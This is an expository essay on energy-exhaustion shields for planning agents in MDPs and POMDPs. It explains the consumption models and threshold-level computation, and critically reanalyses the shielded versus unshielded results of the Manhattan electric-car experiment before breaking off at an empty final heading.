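# Shields against small risks of resource exhaustion, and when they justify a slower policy

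## An agent that can run out of energy, and what a shield does

Driverless cars, drones and planetary rovers have a limited supply of energy, and a vehicle that runs out during a task will usually fail at the task and may crash. Resource exhaustion occurs when an agent's battery, fuel or other supply falls below what its next action needs. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, whether a robot or the software that steers a car. A shield is a computed safeguard against resource exhaustion. At each step, it limits the actions available to the agent so that a stated safety requirement holds, and the agent chooses among them.

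A strict shield can slow the agent down, because the quickest plan often carries a small chance of running out of energy and the shield blocks any such plan. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely the agent is to run out and how serious it would be for the agent to be stranded.

### The planning problem

The usual model for decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (such as the places where a car can be), a set of actions, and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the states that may follow. At each step, the agent picks an action and the next state is drawn from the corresponding distribution. That distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) give the example of a delivery drone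 on a grid of city blocks. When the drone flies north, it lands one cell to the north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it diagonally into the next column, where there may be a building.

In an MDP, the agent always knows which state it is in. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops this assumption, which often fails for real vehicles because the position sensor is noisy or the traffic ahead is out of view. After each step, the agent receives an observation that depends on the true state, but several states can produce the same observation. The agent can use only its history, the sequence of actions and observations so far, to work out which states are possible and how likely each one is. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's next action based on that history.

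Neither model mentions fuel. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, added it by way of an older idea from game theory, the consumption model, and Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, carried the result over to partial observability. The agent has a capacity, a whole number that gives the most it can hold. Each action in each state has a consumption, also a whole number and never negative. Certain states are reload states, such as charging stations, where the supply goes back up to capacity. If the agent holds ℓ units and takes an action that consumes c, its new level follows from a short rule:

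- In an ordinary state, the new level is ℓ − c, provided that c is no larger than ℓ.
- In a reload state, the new level is the capacity minus c, provided that c is no larger than the capacity.
- In every other case the agent has exhausted its resource, and it stays exhausted for good.

*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the rule with a small example in which the capacity is 20 units. One agent starts with 2 units and moves back and forth between an ordinary state and a charger. It uses 2 units on the way to the charger and 1 on the way back, so its levels run 2, 0, 19, 17, and then alternate between 19 and 17. It first reaches the charger with 0 units left, which still counts as safe. A second agent starts with 20 units and repeats a loop that has no charger and whose three steps use 5, 1 and 2 units. Its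 levels run 20, 15, 14, 12, 7, 6, 4, and it then runs out because the next step needs 5.

In the same example, the agent also has a target to reach, and it goes round the loop when an attempt on the target fails. Always shuttling to the charger is safe but never reaches the target, and always trying for the target eventually exhausts the agent's energy. The agent can avoid both problems by trying only when it has at least 10 units of energy, enough to get back to the charger after a failed attempt, and recharging otherwise. A sensible policy must therefore depend on the agent's energy level as well as its location.

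The consumption model keeps the energy level outside the states, and the agent tracks it with a counter. Making the level part of the state would also be correct, but with a capacity of 1,000 it would turn every street corner into 1,001 states, one for each possible charge, even though the number 1,000 takes only ten binary digits to write down. Keeping the level separate is a large part of why Blahoudek and colleagues could compute safe policies in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the written model. The other part is that a refill is a single event in which the car plugs in and waits until it is full, so the model can't describe a partial charge. "Energy" models can, because they let a step add any amount to the supply, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them in general.

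Ajdarów and colleagues assume that the agent can read its own resource level and can tell whether it is at a reload state. Both assumptions are easy to meet for a car with a fuel gauge. If the gauge has a known margin of error, the agent can subtract the margin from the reading and plan with the lower figure.

Some states are goals, and the trip ends when the agent reaches one. Each step has a cost, which may be time, money or anything else the designer wants to keep low. A policy is safe if, within the model, the agent has probability zero of running out of energy. Ajdarów and colleagues set the task of finding the policy with the lowest expected total cost among the safe policies that reach a goal with probability 1. A limit on average consumption would not ensure safety, because a car can stay within that limit over the whole trip and still run out of energy between two chargers.

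### Where shields come from

Classical methods for computing a controller return one action for each state, but that action may become unavailable while the system is running. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) therefore uses "multi-strategies", which give a set of actions for each state, any of which preserves the required property. A multi-strategy is more permissive if it allows more actions. In the paper's running example, a robot has to reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average. One route takes 3.5 moves on average and another takes 5, so the multi-strategy allows both at the start.

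Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, used such sets of actions in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error. Their robot learns the penalty for a move only by making it, so they first compute a safe set of choices and then let the robot experiment within it. They also found that actions taken from safe policies can be unsafe in combination. Suppose the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state is 0.3, and three of four possible policies respect it. Allowing every action used in those three also allows the fourth, under which the probability is 0.36.

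The word "shield" comes from a different source, *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which deals with hardware too complex to verify in full. The paper describes a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may contain complex software to handle sensors, rush hours and weather, but only a few rules are critical, such as never giving both roads a green light at the same time. The shield is a small component between the controller and the lights. If the controller's output would break a critical rule, the shield changes it as little as possible. Otherwise, it passes the output through unchanged.

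*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; AAAI 2018) extended shields to learning agents. The method turns a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment into a game in which the environment may do anything the model permits. An algorithm finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows every action that keeps the agent in this set and blocks the rest. For example, it forces a car heading for a cliff to brake long before the edge, because the set excludes every state from which braking would come too late.

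Their water tank example is closer to the problem of running out of fuel. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve has to keep any new setting for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at the full rate add 6 litres, which from 93 gives 99 and from 94 gives an overflow. This limit is computed by looking ahead, much like the thresholds in a shield for a battery-powered agent, which are the smallest amounts of energy with which the agent can still be sure of reaching the goal.

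A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. In post-posed shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. Post-posed shielding is easier to add to an existing system because the agent need not know that the shield is there, but it complicates learning, because the designer must decide how to assign reward when the shield replaces an action. The designer can penalize the action the agent chose or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, since the agent may never have learned to avoid the unsafe action. Preemptive shielding has a further advantage for an agent that plans ahead, which is that the agent doesn't spend time working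 towards an action that the shield would not allow.

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield is only as good as its model. They also acknowledge a second limit, which is that a shield offering absolute guarantees treats improbable events the same as likely ones.

### How POMCP chooses an action

Ajdarów and colleagues attached their shield to POMCP (partially observable Monte-Carlo planning), an algorithm that Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, designed for problems too large to solve exactly. POMCP plans before each real action rather than computing a complete policy in advance. It simulates many possible futures, each starting from a state drawn at random from those the agent might be in, and a simulator supplies the next state, the observation and the reward. It stores the results in a tree whose branches are possible histories, recording how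 often the simulations have visited each branch and how well they turned out on average. Inside the tree, the algorithm favours actions with a good average, plus a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The score of action a after history h is V(ha) + c·√(log N(h) / N(ha)), where V is the average, N counts visits and c sets the size of the bonus. Once a simulation leaves the tree, a simple rule, usually random choice, selects the remaining actions, and the tree grows by one branch. When the planning time is up, the agent takes the action with the best average, receives a real observation, discards the branches that no longer apply and starts again.

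The shielded version, which Ajdarów and colleagues named FiPOMDP ("Fuel in POMDPs"), differs from POMCP only in that it picks from the actions the shield allows, whether in the tree, in the random continuation or in the final decision. Plain POMCP has no shield, so a rare disaster affects its choices only by changing the averages it computes from simulations. An outcome that occurs in one simulation out of a hundred shifts the average by about a hundredth of its penalty.

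### Two roads

A car with a full battery of 10 units stands at a junction. The fast road takes 10 minutes. It uses 8 units with probability 0.99 and 11 units with probability 0.01, when traffic is bad. The driver cannot tell beforehand which it will be and cannot turn back. The slow road takes 16 minutes, including a stop at a charger, and never needs more than 7 units between charges.

| Road | Time | Units used | Left on arrival | Probability of exhaustion |
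|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 minutes | 8, or 11 in bad traffic | 2, or the car is stranded | 0.01 |
| Slow | 16 minutes | at most 7 before the charger and 7 after | at least 3 | 0 |

In the consumption model, each action in a given state uses a fixed amount of energy, so random traffic has to be represented by different states. Choosing the fast road puts the car into either a "clear" state, where the drive uses 8, or a "congested" one, where it uses 11. Under the update rule, a car that starts with 10 has 2 left after the clear drive. The congested drive uses more than the car can hold, so charging beforehand can't make the fast road safe.

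The fast road saves six minutes but carries a 0.01 probability of running out of energy and being stranded. One option is to forbid the fast road because exhaustion is possible on it. Another is to assign a penalty, in minutes, to being stranded and take the road with the lower expected total of travel time and penalty. The third is to limit the probability of exhaustion and allow the fast road if the limit is at least 0.01.

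## The Manhattan electric-car experiment

Ajdarów and colleagues encountered a version of the two-road choice when they tested their shield on a model of an electric car in Manhattan. Of their seven tests, this was the only one in which the agent reached its goal more often without the shield than with it. They attribute this to a fast route to the goal that the shield rules out because it carries a small risk of running out of energy. That is plausible, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

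### The model and the test

Blahoudek and colleagues built the original Manhattan model from realistic traffic and energy data, assuming that the car's state is always known. Ajdarów and colleagues adapted it to drop that assumption. Their map runs from 42nd Street to 116th Street, with charging stations at their real locations. At each intersection the car picks a direction allowed by the real one-way rules and always goes that way. Only its energy use is random. Each stretch of road has three possible consumption levels, which coarsely approximate real driving. The levels and their probabilities come from Uber's traffic speeds for New York and Tesla's efficiency figures for its Roadster.

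The car can't observe the state of the traffic, which is low, medium or peak. Traffic changes between these states with probabilities given to the planner, and the current state determines how likely each consumption level is. The model has 22,434 states and 7,478 observations, or exactly three states per observation, as expected if traffic is the only thing hidden from the car.

The battery holds 1,000 units of energy. The planner runs 100 simulations before each decision, and a run stops after 1,000 decisions if the car has not reached the goal. Each step adds the energy it uses to the total the planner tries to minimize, and reaching the goal subtracts 1,000. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the car doesn't run out of energy, and the hit rate is the share in which it reaches the goal in time.

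Ajdarów and colleagues compared 100 runs of FiPOMDP, their shielded planner, with 100 runs of plain POMCP. Because POMCP does not account for energy, they gave it a "breakdown" state, which the agent enters when it runs out of energy and from which it can never reach the goal. They penalized a breakdown the same as any other failure to reach the goal.

The table gives the results for all seven tests. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is with the shield and the second is without it. SD is the standard deviation of the cost across runs.

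| Test | States | Observations | Survival rate (%) | Hit rate (%) | Mean cost with shield (SD) | Mean cost without shield (SD) | Seconds per decision | Seconds to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, simple | 8 | 6 | 100 / 99.9 | 99.5 / 99.4 | 310.61 (1942.14) | 311.59 (1941.99) | 0.05 / 0.02 | under 1 |
| Tiger, fuzzy | 8 | 6 | 100 / 86.8 | 57.3 / 48.5 | 1019.95 (2031.03) | 914.87 (1859.81) | 0.08 / 0.02 | under 1 |
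| Underwater vehicle, 8×8 | 64 | 64 | 100 / 61 | 98 / 60 | −969.81 (153.61) | −555.75 (538.11) | 3.21 / 1.91 | 10.65 |
| Underwater vehicle, 12×12 | 144 | 144 | 100 / 8 | 92 / 7 | −898.48 (295.92) | 23.76 (279.29) | 10.48 / 9.49 | 76.99 |
| Underwater vehicle, 16×16 | 256 | 256 | 100 / 4 | 87 / 3 | −839.29 (364.92) | 67.52 (185.62) | 22.21 / 18.23 | 215.18 |
| Underwater vehicle, 20×20 | 400 | 400 | 100 / 6 | 87 / 5 | −839.08 (364.83) | 45.77 (237.57) | 34.06 / 28.94 | 493.87 |
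| Manhattan car | 22,434 | 7,478 | 100 / 99 | 50 / 56 | 2745.3 (2845.06) | 2352.88 (2935.04) | 13.02 / 13.36 | 65 |

The shielded car never ran out of energy, while the unshielded car ran out once. The shielded car reached the goal 50 times and the unshielded car 56 times, and the shielded car's mean cost was about 392 higher. Computing the shield took 65 seconds before the car set off, and using it did not noticeably change the planner's time per decision.

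### Where the shield raised the hit rate

The other six tests come from two older benchmarks. In one, an unmanned underwater vehicle crosses a square grid. A strong move uses 2 units of energy and always goes in the intended direction. A weak move uses 1 unit, but the current may push the vehicle sideways. The position sensor may report a neighbouring cell instead of the correct one. On the smallest grid, the battery holds 12 units and a run lasts at most 100 decisions, with 1,000 simulations before each decision. The vehicle reached the goal on this grid in 98 runs out of 100 with the shield and in 60 without it. On the larger grids, the unshielded vehicle nearly always ran out of energy and reached the goal in 3% to 7% of runs, compared with 87% to 92% with the shield.

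For these grids, the authors set the size of POMCP's bonus for seldom-tried actions by hand, choosing the values that gave the best hit rates. Both planners used the same settings, so if the authors tuned them on the shielded planner, the comparison favours the shield somewhat. This is unlikely to account for gaps of 38 to 85 points.

The other benchmark is Tiger, a standard test problem for planning under partial observability. The agent stands in front of two doors, with a treasure behind one and a tiger behind the other. It can listen for the tiger before opening a door, but it sometimes mishears. Listening once uses one unit from a supply of 10, and each time the agent recharges, the tiger and the treasure swap places with probability 0.2. A run counts as a hit once the agent opens either door.

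In the simple version of Tiger, where the agent hears correctly 85% of the time, the shield made almost no difference. In the fuzzy version, the agent hears correctly only 60% of the time, so it has to listen longer and recharge more often. There the shield raised the hit rate from 48.5% to 57.3% over 1,000 runs, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. The mean cost also rose, from 915 to 1,020. That rise is within the noise, but it may be real, because an agent that opens more doors will also open more wrong ones, and each encounter with the tiger adds 5,000 to the cost.

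Most of the contrast with Manhattan is explained by why the unshielded agents missed their goals. An agent that runs out of energy can't reach the goal, so every exhausted run is also a miss. On the 8×8 grid, the unshielded vehicle missed 40 times, 39 of them because it ran out of energy, so preventing exhaustion could remove nearly all the misses. In Manhattan, the unshielded car missed 44 times, but exhaustion caused only one of the misses. In the other 43 runs, it still had energy after 1,000 decisions but had not arrived. Preventing exhaustion there could therefore bring almost no benefit, and any restriction the shield placed on the car's route could only worsen the results unless it also made the search easier.

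The shield may well have made the search easier on the grids. Ajdarów and colleagues suggest that it helps the planner explore by removing the parts of the grid from which exhaustion is unavoidable, so that the planner simulates more promising routes.

### The fast policy

Ajdarów and colleagues write that one policy in the Manhattan model reaches the goal quickly but with a small risk of exhaustion. They say the unshielded agent follows it, while the shielded agent finds a safe but slower one. They conclude that shields protect even against low risks, and they call the risk here "practically significant".

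The direction of the gap agrees with theory for perfect planners. The unshielded car can follow any policy the shielded car can, with the same results, so its best policy must be at least as good.

But neither planner was close to perfect. The shield allows only actions after which the car can still be sure of reaching the goal eventually, but the shielded car failed to arrive in half of its runs. The map covers 74 streets from south to north, so a direct trip should take far fewer than 1,000 decisions. Ajdarów and colleagues suspect that the planner gets too little guidance, because the costs along the way are a poor guide to where the goal lies. They prove that the shielded planner's choices approach the best safe ones as the number of simulations grows without limit, but in Manhattan it had only 100 simulations per decision. With planners this weak, a gap in the hit rate could come from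 how well each of them happened to search rather than from the policies that the shield removed.

The explanation also fits the unshielded car's results poorly. If the car was following a fast policy with about a 1% risk of exhaustion, it should have reached the goal far more often than 56 times in 100. Perhaps it found the fast route in some runs and wandered in the others. The paper doesn't give a route, travel times or a computed probability of exhaustion for the fast policy, so there is no direct way to check.

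### What 100 runs can establish

One exhaustion in 100 runs leaves the size of the risk very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true risks compatible with the result, is about 0.03% to 5.4%, or from one trip in several thousand to about one in 18. The shielded car's result of zero exhaustions is more certain because it follows from a proof about the model and doesn't depend on the number of runs.

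The gap in hit rates is even weaker evidence. The difference of 6 points is about 0.85 standard errors, and if the shield had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur in about 40% of experiments of this size. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about 8 points in the shield's favour to about 20 points against it. The gap in mean cost is 392, which is only about 0.96 standard errors because the cost varied so much between runs. By comparison, the gap in hit rates on the 8×8 underwater grid is more than six standard errors.

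An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points at the usual 5% significance level would have required about 1,080 runs with each planner, but the experiment had 100. It therefore doesn't show whether the shield slowed the car down.

### What the hit rate and the cost measure

The cost is the energy used, minus 1,000 if the car arrives. Without that arrival bonus, the shielded car used about 3,245 units of energy per run, or more than three full batteries. Much of that presumably comes from runs in which the car drove around until the decisions ran out. The paper doesn't report how long the successful trips took, so "slower" is an inference from fewer arrivals and higher energy use.

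A miss means only that the car did not reach its goal within 1,000 decisions. A shielded car that misses is delayed, because the shield keeps it in situations from which a safe route to the goal still exists. A car with a flat battery is stuck. Both count as misses in the hit rate, although the difference matters a great deal to a real driver.

The survival rate has a similar weakness, because it measures only whether the car has run out of energy by the end of the run. An unshielded car still moving then may already have too little energy to reach any charger, so 99% could overstate how safe its driving was. The shield prevents this situation as well as running out.

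### The missing penalty comparison

The experiment penalized the unshielded planner no more for running out of energy than for failing to arrive, so a policy that accepts one breakdown in exchange for six extra arrivals is good by that standard. An owner who has to pay for a tow truck, or who may be stranded somewhere dangerous, would judge the policy differently.

In a footnote to their November 2022 preprint, Ajdarów and colleagues promised that the final version would include a comparison with a planner that is heavily penalized for exhaustion. The version published at AAAI 2023 has no such comparison. The experiment therefore compares a planner that is never allowed to run out of energy with one that treats running out as an ordinary failure. It does not show how a planner would perform if it were free to take the risk but faced a realistic penalty for running out, or how large that penalty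 would have to be before the slower policy was worth choosing.

The result of such a test is hard to guess, partly because the planner runs so few simulations. Suppose the risky route carries a 1% chance of exhaustion and the planner runs all 100 simulations on it. The probability that none of them ends in exhaustion is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and in those cases even an enormous penalty would not affect the planner's choice. In practice the planner divides its simulations between several directions, which makes it more likely to miss the risk. A fair test would need many more simulations per decision as well as a larger penalty.

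### Later experiments

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Manhattan experiment. The closest independent test is in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023), which also attached shields to POMCP. In Refuel, one of its benchmarks, a robot on a grid must reach a target without hitting an obstacle or running out of battery, and its sensors are unreliable for both location and charge. The robot receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each move and 3 for each recharge.

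The paper's main contribution to this question is a comparison of two ways to apply the same shield. In "prior pruning", the planner removes unsafe actions from its immediate decision but not from its simulations of the future. In "on-the-fly backtracking", it removes them from both. On a 9×9 grid with a battery of 6 units, the unshielded robot's average return was 742. With prior pruning the return fell to −262, which suggests that the robot kept moving and recharging but hardly ever arrived. With on-the-fly backtracking it rose to 905.

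Sheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the planner's estimates. With prior pruning, the planner values an action by simulating futures that include unsafe moves, which the robot will not be allowed to make. FiPOMDP applies its shield throughout the simulations, so this flaw can't explain the lower hit rate in Manhattan.

The Refuel results are further evidence that a shield can help an agent reach its goal when exhaustion is common. On a 12×12 grid, the unshielded robot's average return was −199, because it spent most of its time with a flat battery. Sheng and colleagues computed a version of the shield room by room and applied it inside the simulations, which raised the average return to 934. They averaged over only 10 runs and gave no measure of spread. A robot with a flat battery also loses just 1 point for each step it sits idle, and like Ajdarów and colleagues, they did not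 compare the shield with a planner that is penalized heavily for running out.

*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024), also from Novotný's group, uses the same Manhattan streets for a different task, in which a car accepts or declines maintenance requests. The car earns 1 for each request it serves and incurs a penalty of 0.1 for each one it accepts but fails to serve in time. Its expected total penalty must stay below a limit. The task doesn't involve the battery, so the results neither confirm nor undermine the earlier ones.

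CC-POMCP, an existing planner that Kurečka and colleagues used for comparison, was clearly too cautious. It kept within the limit more often than their own method did, but only by declining almost every request, and it earned as little as a tenth as much. Their testing was also more thorough than the earlier paper's, with 600 variants of the task, 300 runs of each, and a statistical test of whether the planner had kept close to the limit.

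The original experiment could be repeated on the same scale or a larger one. The code is public as *FiPOMDP*, with a guide to reproducing the experiments. The shielding software developed from Brlej's bachelor's thesis, *Synthesizing Resource-Shielded Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which Novotný supervised. At about 13 seconds per decision, a Manhattan run that uses all 1,000 decisions takes more than three and a half hours. At that speed, 1,080 runs with each planner would take at most about 7,900 hours of computing, and less in practice because about half of the runs reach the goal early.

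## The case for excluding every path that can end in exhaustion

The strictest answer to the two-road choice is to forbid the fast road. A designer who takes this view rejects any plan that can leave the car stranded, however unlikely that is. This method blocks an action only if some possible outcome would leave the agent unable to guarantee a safe arrival, and it allows every other action.

### Threshold levels

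The method depends on the threshold level, which is the smallest amount of resource that lets the agent reach the goal without exhaustion with probability 1 within the model. Each situation has its own threshold level, which is infinite where even a full battery would not be enough. Ajdarów and colleagues say the agent is in a trap when it holds less than the threshold level. An agent in a trap may still have some charge and may even reach the goal by luck, but no policy can guarantee a safe arrival.

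The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome leaves the agent with at least the threshold level for the situation that results. When the agent can see its state, the amount it needs for action a in state s is a simple sum:

need(s, a) = C(s, a) + the highest threshold level among the states that may follow

C(s, a) is the action's consumption. If the sum exceeds the capacity, the need is infinite. If s is a reload state and the sum fits within the capacity, the need is 0, because the agent refills before it acts. The threshold level of a state is the lowest need among its actions.

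In the two-road example, the threshold level at the destination is 0. On the fast road, the threshold level is 8 if the car finds the road clear and infinite if it finds congestion, because the congested drive needs 11 units and the battery holds only 10. Taking the fast road can lead to either state, so the shield uses the higher level and blocks that road however full the battery is. The slow road needs 7 units to reach the charger, where the threshold level is 0 because a full battery covers the remaining 7. The threshold level at the junction is therefore 7. A car with 10 units there may take the slow road, but a car with 6 is in a trap.

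This calculation depends on the size of the battery but not on the 0.01 probability of bad traffic. If the battery held 11 units instead of 10, the shield would allow a fully charged car to take the fast road, and the car would save six minutes at no risk.

The formula also gives the 10-unit limit in the five-state example of Blahoudek and colleagues, in which an agent with a capacity of 20 units divides its time between a charger and attempts on a target. An attempt uses 5 units and fails half the time, and returning to the charger after a failure uses 5 more. Returning directly, without an attempt, uses only 2. The shield therefore allows only the direct return when the agent has 2 to 9 units, and both actions when it has 10 or more.

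The shield blocks an action if the agent could not recover from its bad outcome, even when that outcome occurs only once in a hundred trips. It allows an action that fails half the time if the agent can recover from the failure.

### Computing the thresholds

The formula defines each threshold level in terms of others, and most maps contain loops, so finding the levels takes repeated calculation. Blahoudek and colleagues do this calculation in stages for an agent that can see its state.

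The algorithm first solves for survival alone. It gives each charger the value 0 and every other state infinity. In each round, it then recalculates every state's value. For each action, it adds the energy the action uses to the highest value among the states that may follow, then keeps the lowest total. The values stop changing after at most as many rounds as there are states. Each value is then the energy the agent needs to be sure of reaching a charger.

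Some chargers are useless because an agent leaving them with a full battery still can't be sure of reaching a charger again. The algorithm stops counting these as chargers and repeats the calculation, which may expose others. One of the paper's diagrams has four chargers, and only one fails the test at first. Once the algorithm removes it, two more fail because an agent leaving either of them can't be sure of reaching a remaining charger.

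Next, the algorithm looks for one outcome of each action that could lead towards the target and checks that the agent would survive all the others. It then removes every charger from which the agent can't safely try for the target, and repeats the calculation until there are no more to remove. From each remaining charger, the agent can try for the target with some chance of success and recharge if it fails. Because it can repeat this indefinitely, it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

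The method ensures that the agent has enough energy even if every step has its worst outcome, but it relies on an attempt eventually succeeding if the agent repeats it often enough. If an opponent could choose the outcomes in the five-state example, every attempt might fail, and no policy could guarantee reaching the target.

### When the agent cannot see its state

An agent that can't see its state can keep a list of the states it might be in. After each action, it replaces every state with all its possible successors and crosses out those that don't fit the new observation. Changes in the fuel level can also rule out states. If the level has just fallen by 11 units, the car can't have been on a clear road that uses 8. The agent doesn't need to know how likely each state is, because an action must be safe in all of them.

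The calculation requires that states which look alike to the agent also use the same amount of energy. Where they don't, Ajdarów and colleagues insert an extra state after each action, in which the agent observes how much energy the action used. This gives the agent no new information, since it could already read that amount off its gauge.

To use the existing algorithm, Ajdarów and colleagues build a larger model in which each state combines a list with a guess about which state on the list the agent is in. The list alone is not enough, because any actual path to the goal starts from one particular state. They call the guess a token and adapt the method from an older construction for POMDPs without resources. After each action, the token moves to a possible successor of the marked state. If the observation rules out all such successors, the token becomes empty and stays empty.

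Running the algorithm directly on this larger model still gives wrong answers. Ajdarów and colleagues show this with an agent that, after one step, is in one of two places that look the same. Each place requires a different action, and the wrong one can leave the agent stuck at a charger, never reaching the goal. No policy can guarantee avoiding this, because the agent doesn't know which place it is in. But the larger model includes the agent's guess in the state, so the algorithm can choose whichever action suits the guess. It finds a policy that looks safe and certain to reach the goal but works only if the agent's guesses are always right.

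The algorithm corrects this by removing useless reload states, much as in the fully visible case. For every list containing only reload states, it checks under each guess whether the agent would have a safe policy with some chance of reaching the goal. If any guess fails, the algorithm no longer lets the agent recharge with that list, whichever state the token marks. Losing one reload state can make others useless, so the algorithm repeats the test until a round removes nothing. In the example, any list of reload states that includes the dead-end charger fails. An agent that stayed at that charger would now run out of energy in the model, so the algorithm correctly finds that no safe policy is certain to reach the goal.

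After the last round, all guesses on the same list have the same threshold level, so the guess no longer matters. The algorithm then works back one step to find the level required for each action, which is the highest value across all states on the list and all outcomes.

The proof that this is enough uses a policy in which the agent guesses. The agent travels safely to a usable reload state, picks a state at random from its list and follows a plan that could reach the goal if the pick is right. The plan is safe even if the pick is wrong, so the agent can recharge and guess again. Given unlimited attempts, it reaches the goal with probability 1.

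### What an exact shield guarantees

Ajdarów and colleagues call a shield exact if it has three properties:

- Every policy that uses only allowed actions is safe.
- Every such policy also stays out of traps.
- Every safe policy that reaches the goal with probability 1 uses only allowed actions.

The first two properties keep the agent safe, and the last keeps the shield from restricting it more than safety requires. A shield that kept the car parked at a charger would be safe but would lack the last property. An exact shield never rules out the fastest safe policy, so if the agent is slow, the cause is either the ban on risk or the planner's choices.

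None of the properties ensures that the agent reaches its goal. In the five-state example, an agent that only shuttles to the charger stays out of traps, so the planner has to move it toward the goal. The shielded car in Manhattan could therefore miss its goal in half of its runs without breaking any guarantee.

Each model has only one exact shield, apart from what the shield allows after exhaustion, when its choices no longer matter. Two teams using the same model must therefore get the same set of allowed actions. If they think the result is too strict, they have to change the model or accept some risk of exhaustion.

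The shield is simple to use. It stores one number for each list and action, and allows the action if the agent has at least that much energy. Computing those numbers is hard because the number of possible lists doubles with each state added to the model. The theorem gives a running time of 2^|S| times a polynomial, where |S| is the number of states. The appendix gives a larger bound, with the exponential factor squared.

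For the Manhattan model, 2^|S| has more than 6,700 digits, yet the computation took about a minute. The bound covers models in which the agent might confuse any state with any other, but in Manhattan an observation leaves at most three possible states. These form up to seven lists per observation, or about 52,000 for the whole map. The exact method is practical when the agent is unsure of only a few things at a time, but it may be infeasible when the agent has very little idea which state it is in.

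### Why forbid the risk outright

The main argument is that exhaustion is permanent. Taking the slow road adds six minutes to a car's trip, but running out of energy ends the trip and rules out any later choices. The strength of this argument depends on what happens to the agent afterwards. A flat battery may end a planetary rover's mission, but a driver can usually call a tow truck.

Another advantage is that the designer only needs to know which outcomes are possible and how much energy each action uses. The method doesn't require a penalty for being stranded, which people may disagree about, or the probability of each outcome. The larger model that Ajdarów and colleagues build discards the original probabilities and treats all possible next states as equally likely, which has no effect on the shield. The planner still uses probabilities to look for an efficient route among the allowed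 actions. If they are wrong, the car may take longer than it should, but it won't run out of energy as long as the list of possible outcomes is right.

This matters for planners that rely on sampling, such as the one in Manhattan, because they can miss a rare outcome. The shield accounts for every outcome in the model before the car sets off, whether or not the simulations include it.

A designer can attach the same shield to any planner that tracks the resource level and the list of possible states. Updating the list takes at most quadratic time. The planner keeps its own strengths because the shield only removes some of its options. A team can therefore replace a planner with a better one, or with a learned one that nobody fully understands, without proving again that the vehicle is safe.

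A zero risk limit also prevents the problem that Junges and colleagues found, in which actions from acceptable policies break the limit when combined. Every allowed action leaves the agent with at least the threshold level, and from there it has a safe policy whatever it did before. The planner can therefore mix allowed actions in any order without tracking how much risk earlier choices have used up.

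### A one-in-a-million outcome

The rule depends only on the worst possible outcome, so it excludes an action whether that outcome has a one-in-a-million chance or an even chance. Suppose the chance of bad traffic on the fast road were one in a million. Over a million trips, taking the slow road would add 6 million minutes of driving, or more than 11 years, to prevent one stranding on average, and few car owners would accept that.

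One reply is that the designer can often remove the obstacle. A slightly larger battery, or a charger halfway along the fast road, would make that road safe even in bad traffic. This helps someone still designing the vehicle or the charging network, but it is little use to someone who already owns the car.

Another reply is that nobody may know whether the chance is one in a million or one in a thousand. Even a very small risk adds up for a fleet that makes the same trip many times a day. Both points favour caution, but they do not show that the acceptable risk is zero.

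The designer could also leave very unlikely outcomes out of the model. The Manhattan model already does something like this, because a real car may occasionally use more than the highest of the model's three consumption levels. Any usable model has to omit some outcomes, so this reply is realistic. But it gives up part of the position, because the designer is now judging some events too unlikely to count, and the shield doesn't protect against them.

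I have no full answer to the objection when the probability is well known and the loss is limited, as with a car that a tow truck can reach.

### When every action carries some risk

The strict rule can also leave the agent with no allowed action. Ajdarów and colleagues prove that a safe policy that reaches the goal exists exactly when the shield allows at least one action at the start. If no such policy exists, the shield blocks every action, including those that would almost certainly work. In the two-road example, this happens to a car that starts with 6 units, even if the slow road's first leg hardly ever uses the full 7.

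Within the model, though, the shield can block every action only at the start. If it does, the designer learns before departure that the task has no safe solution, and can charge the battery first, add a charger or choose an easier goal. Any allowed action leaves the agent at or above the threshold level, where the shield always allows some further action, so an agent whose first action is allowed will never find all its options blocked later.

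Relaxing the goal while keeping the safety requirement may also help. An exact shield requires that the agent be certain to reach its goal as well as survive, so it can block every action even when the agent could keep recharging forever. The survival thresholds that Blahoudek and colleagues compute first are never higher than the thresholds for reaching the goal, so a shield based on survival alone may still allow some actions. It could keep a rover running while its operators look for a better plan.

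The strict rule doesn't help when an unexpected headwind leaves a drone without enough energy for any route home. Hovering uses energy too, so waiting is also risky. The drone might have a 99% chance of reaching one landing site and a 50% chance of reaching another, but the rule blocks both and gives no reason to prefer the first. To plan for such emergencies, a designer has to compare probabilities.

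### Robots that keep a way home

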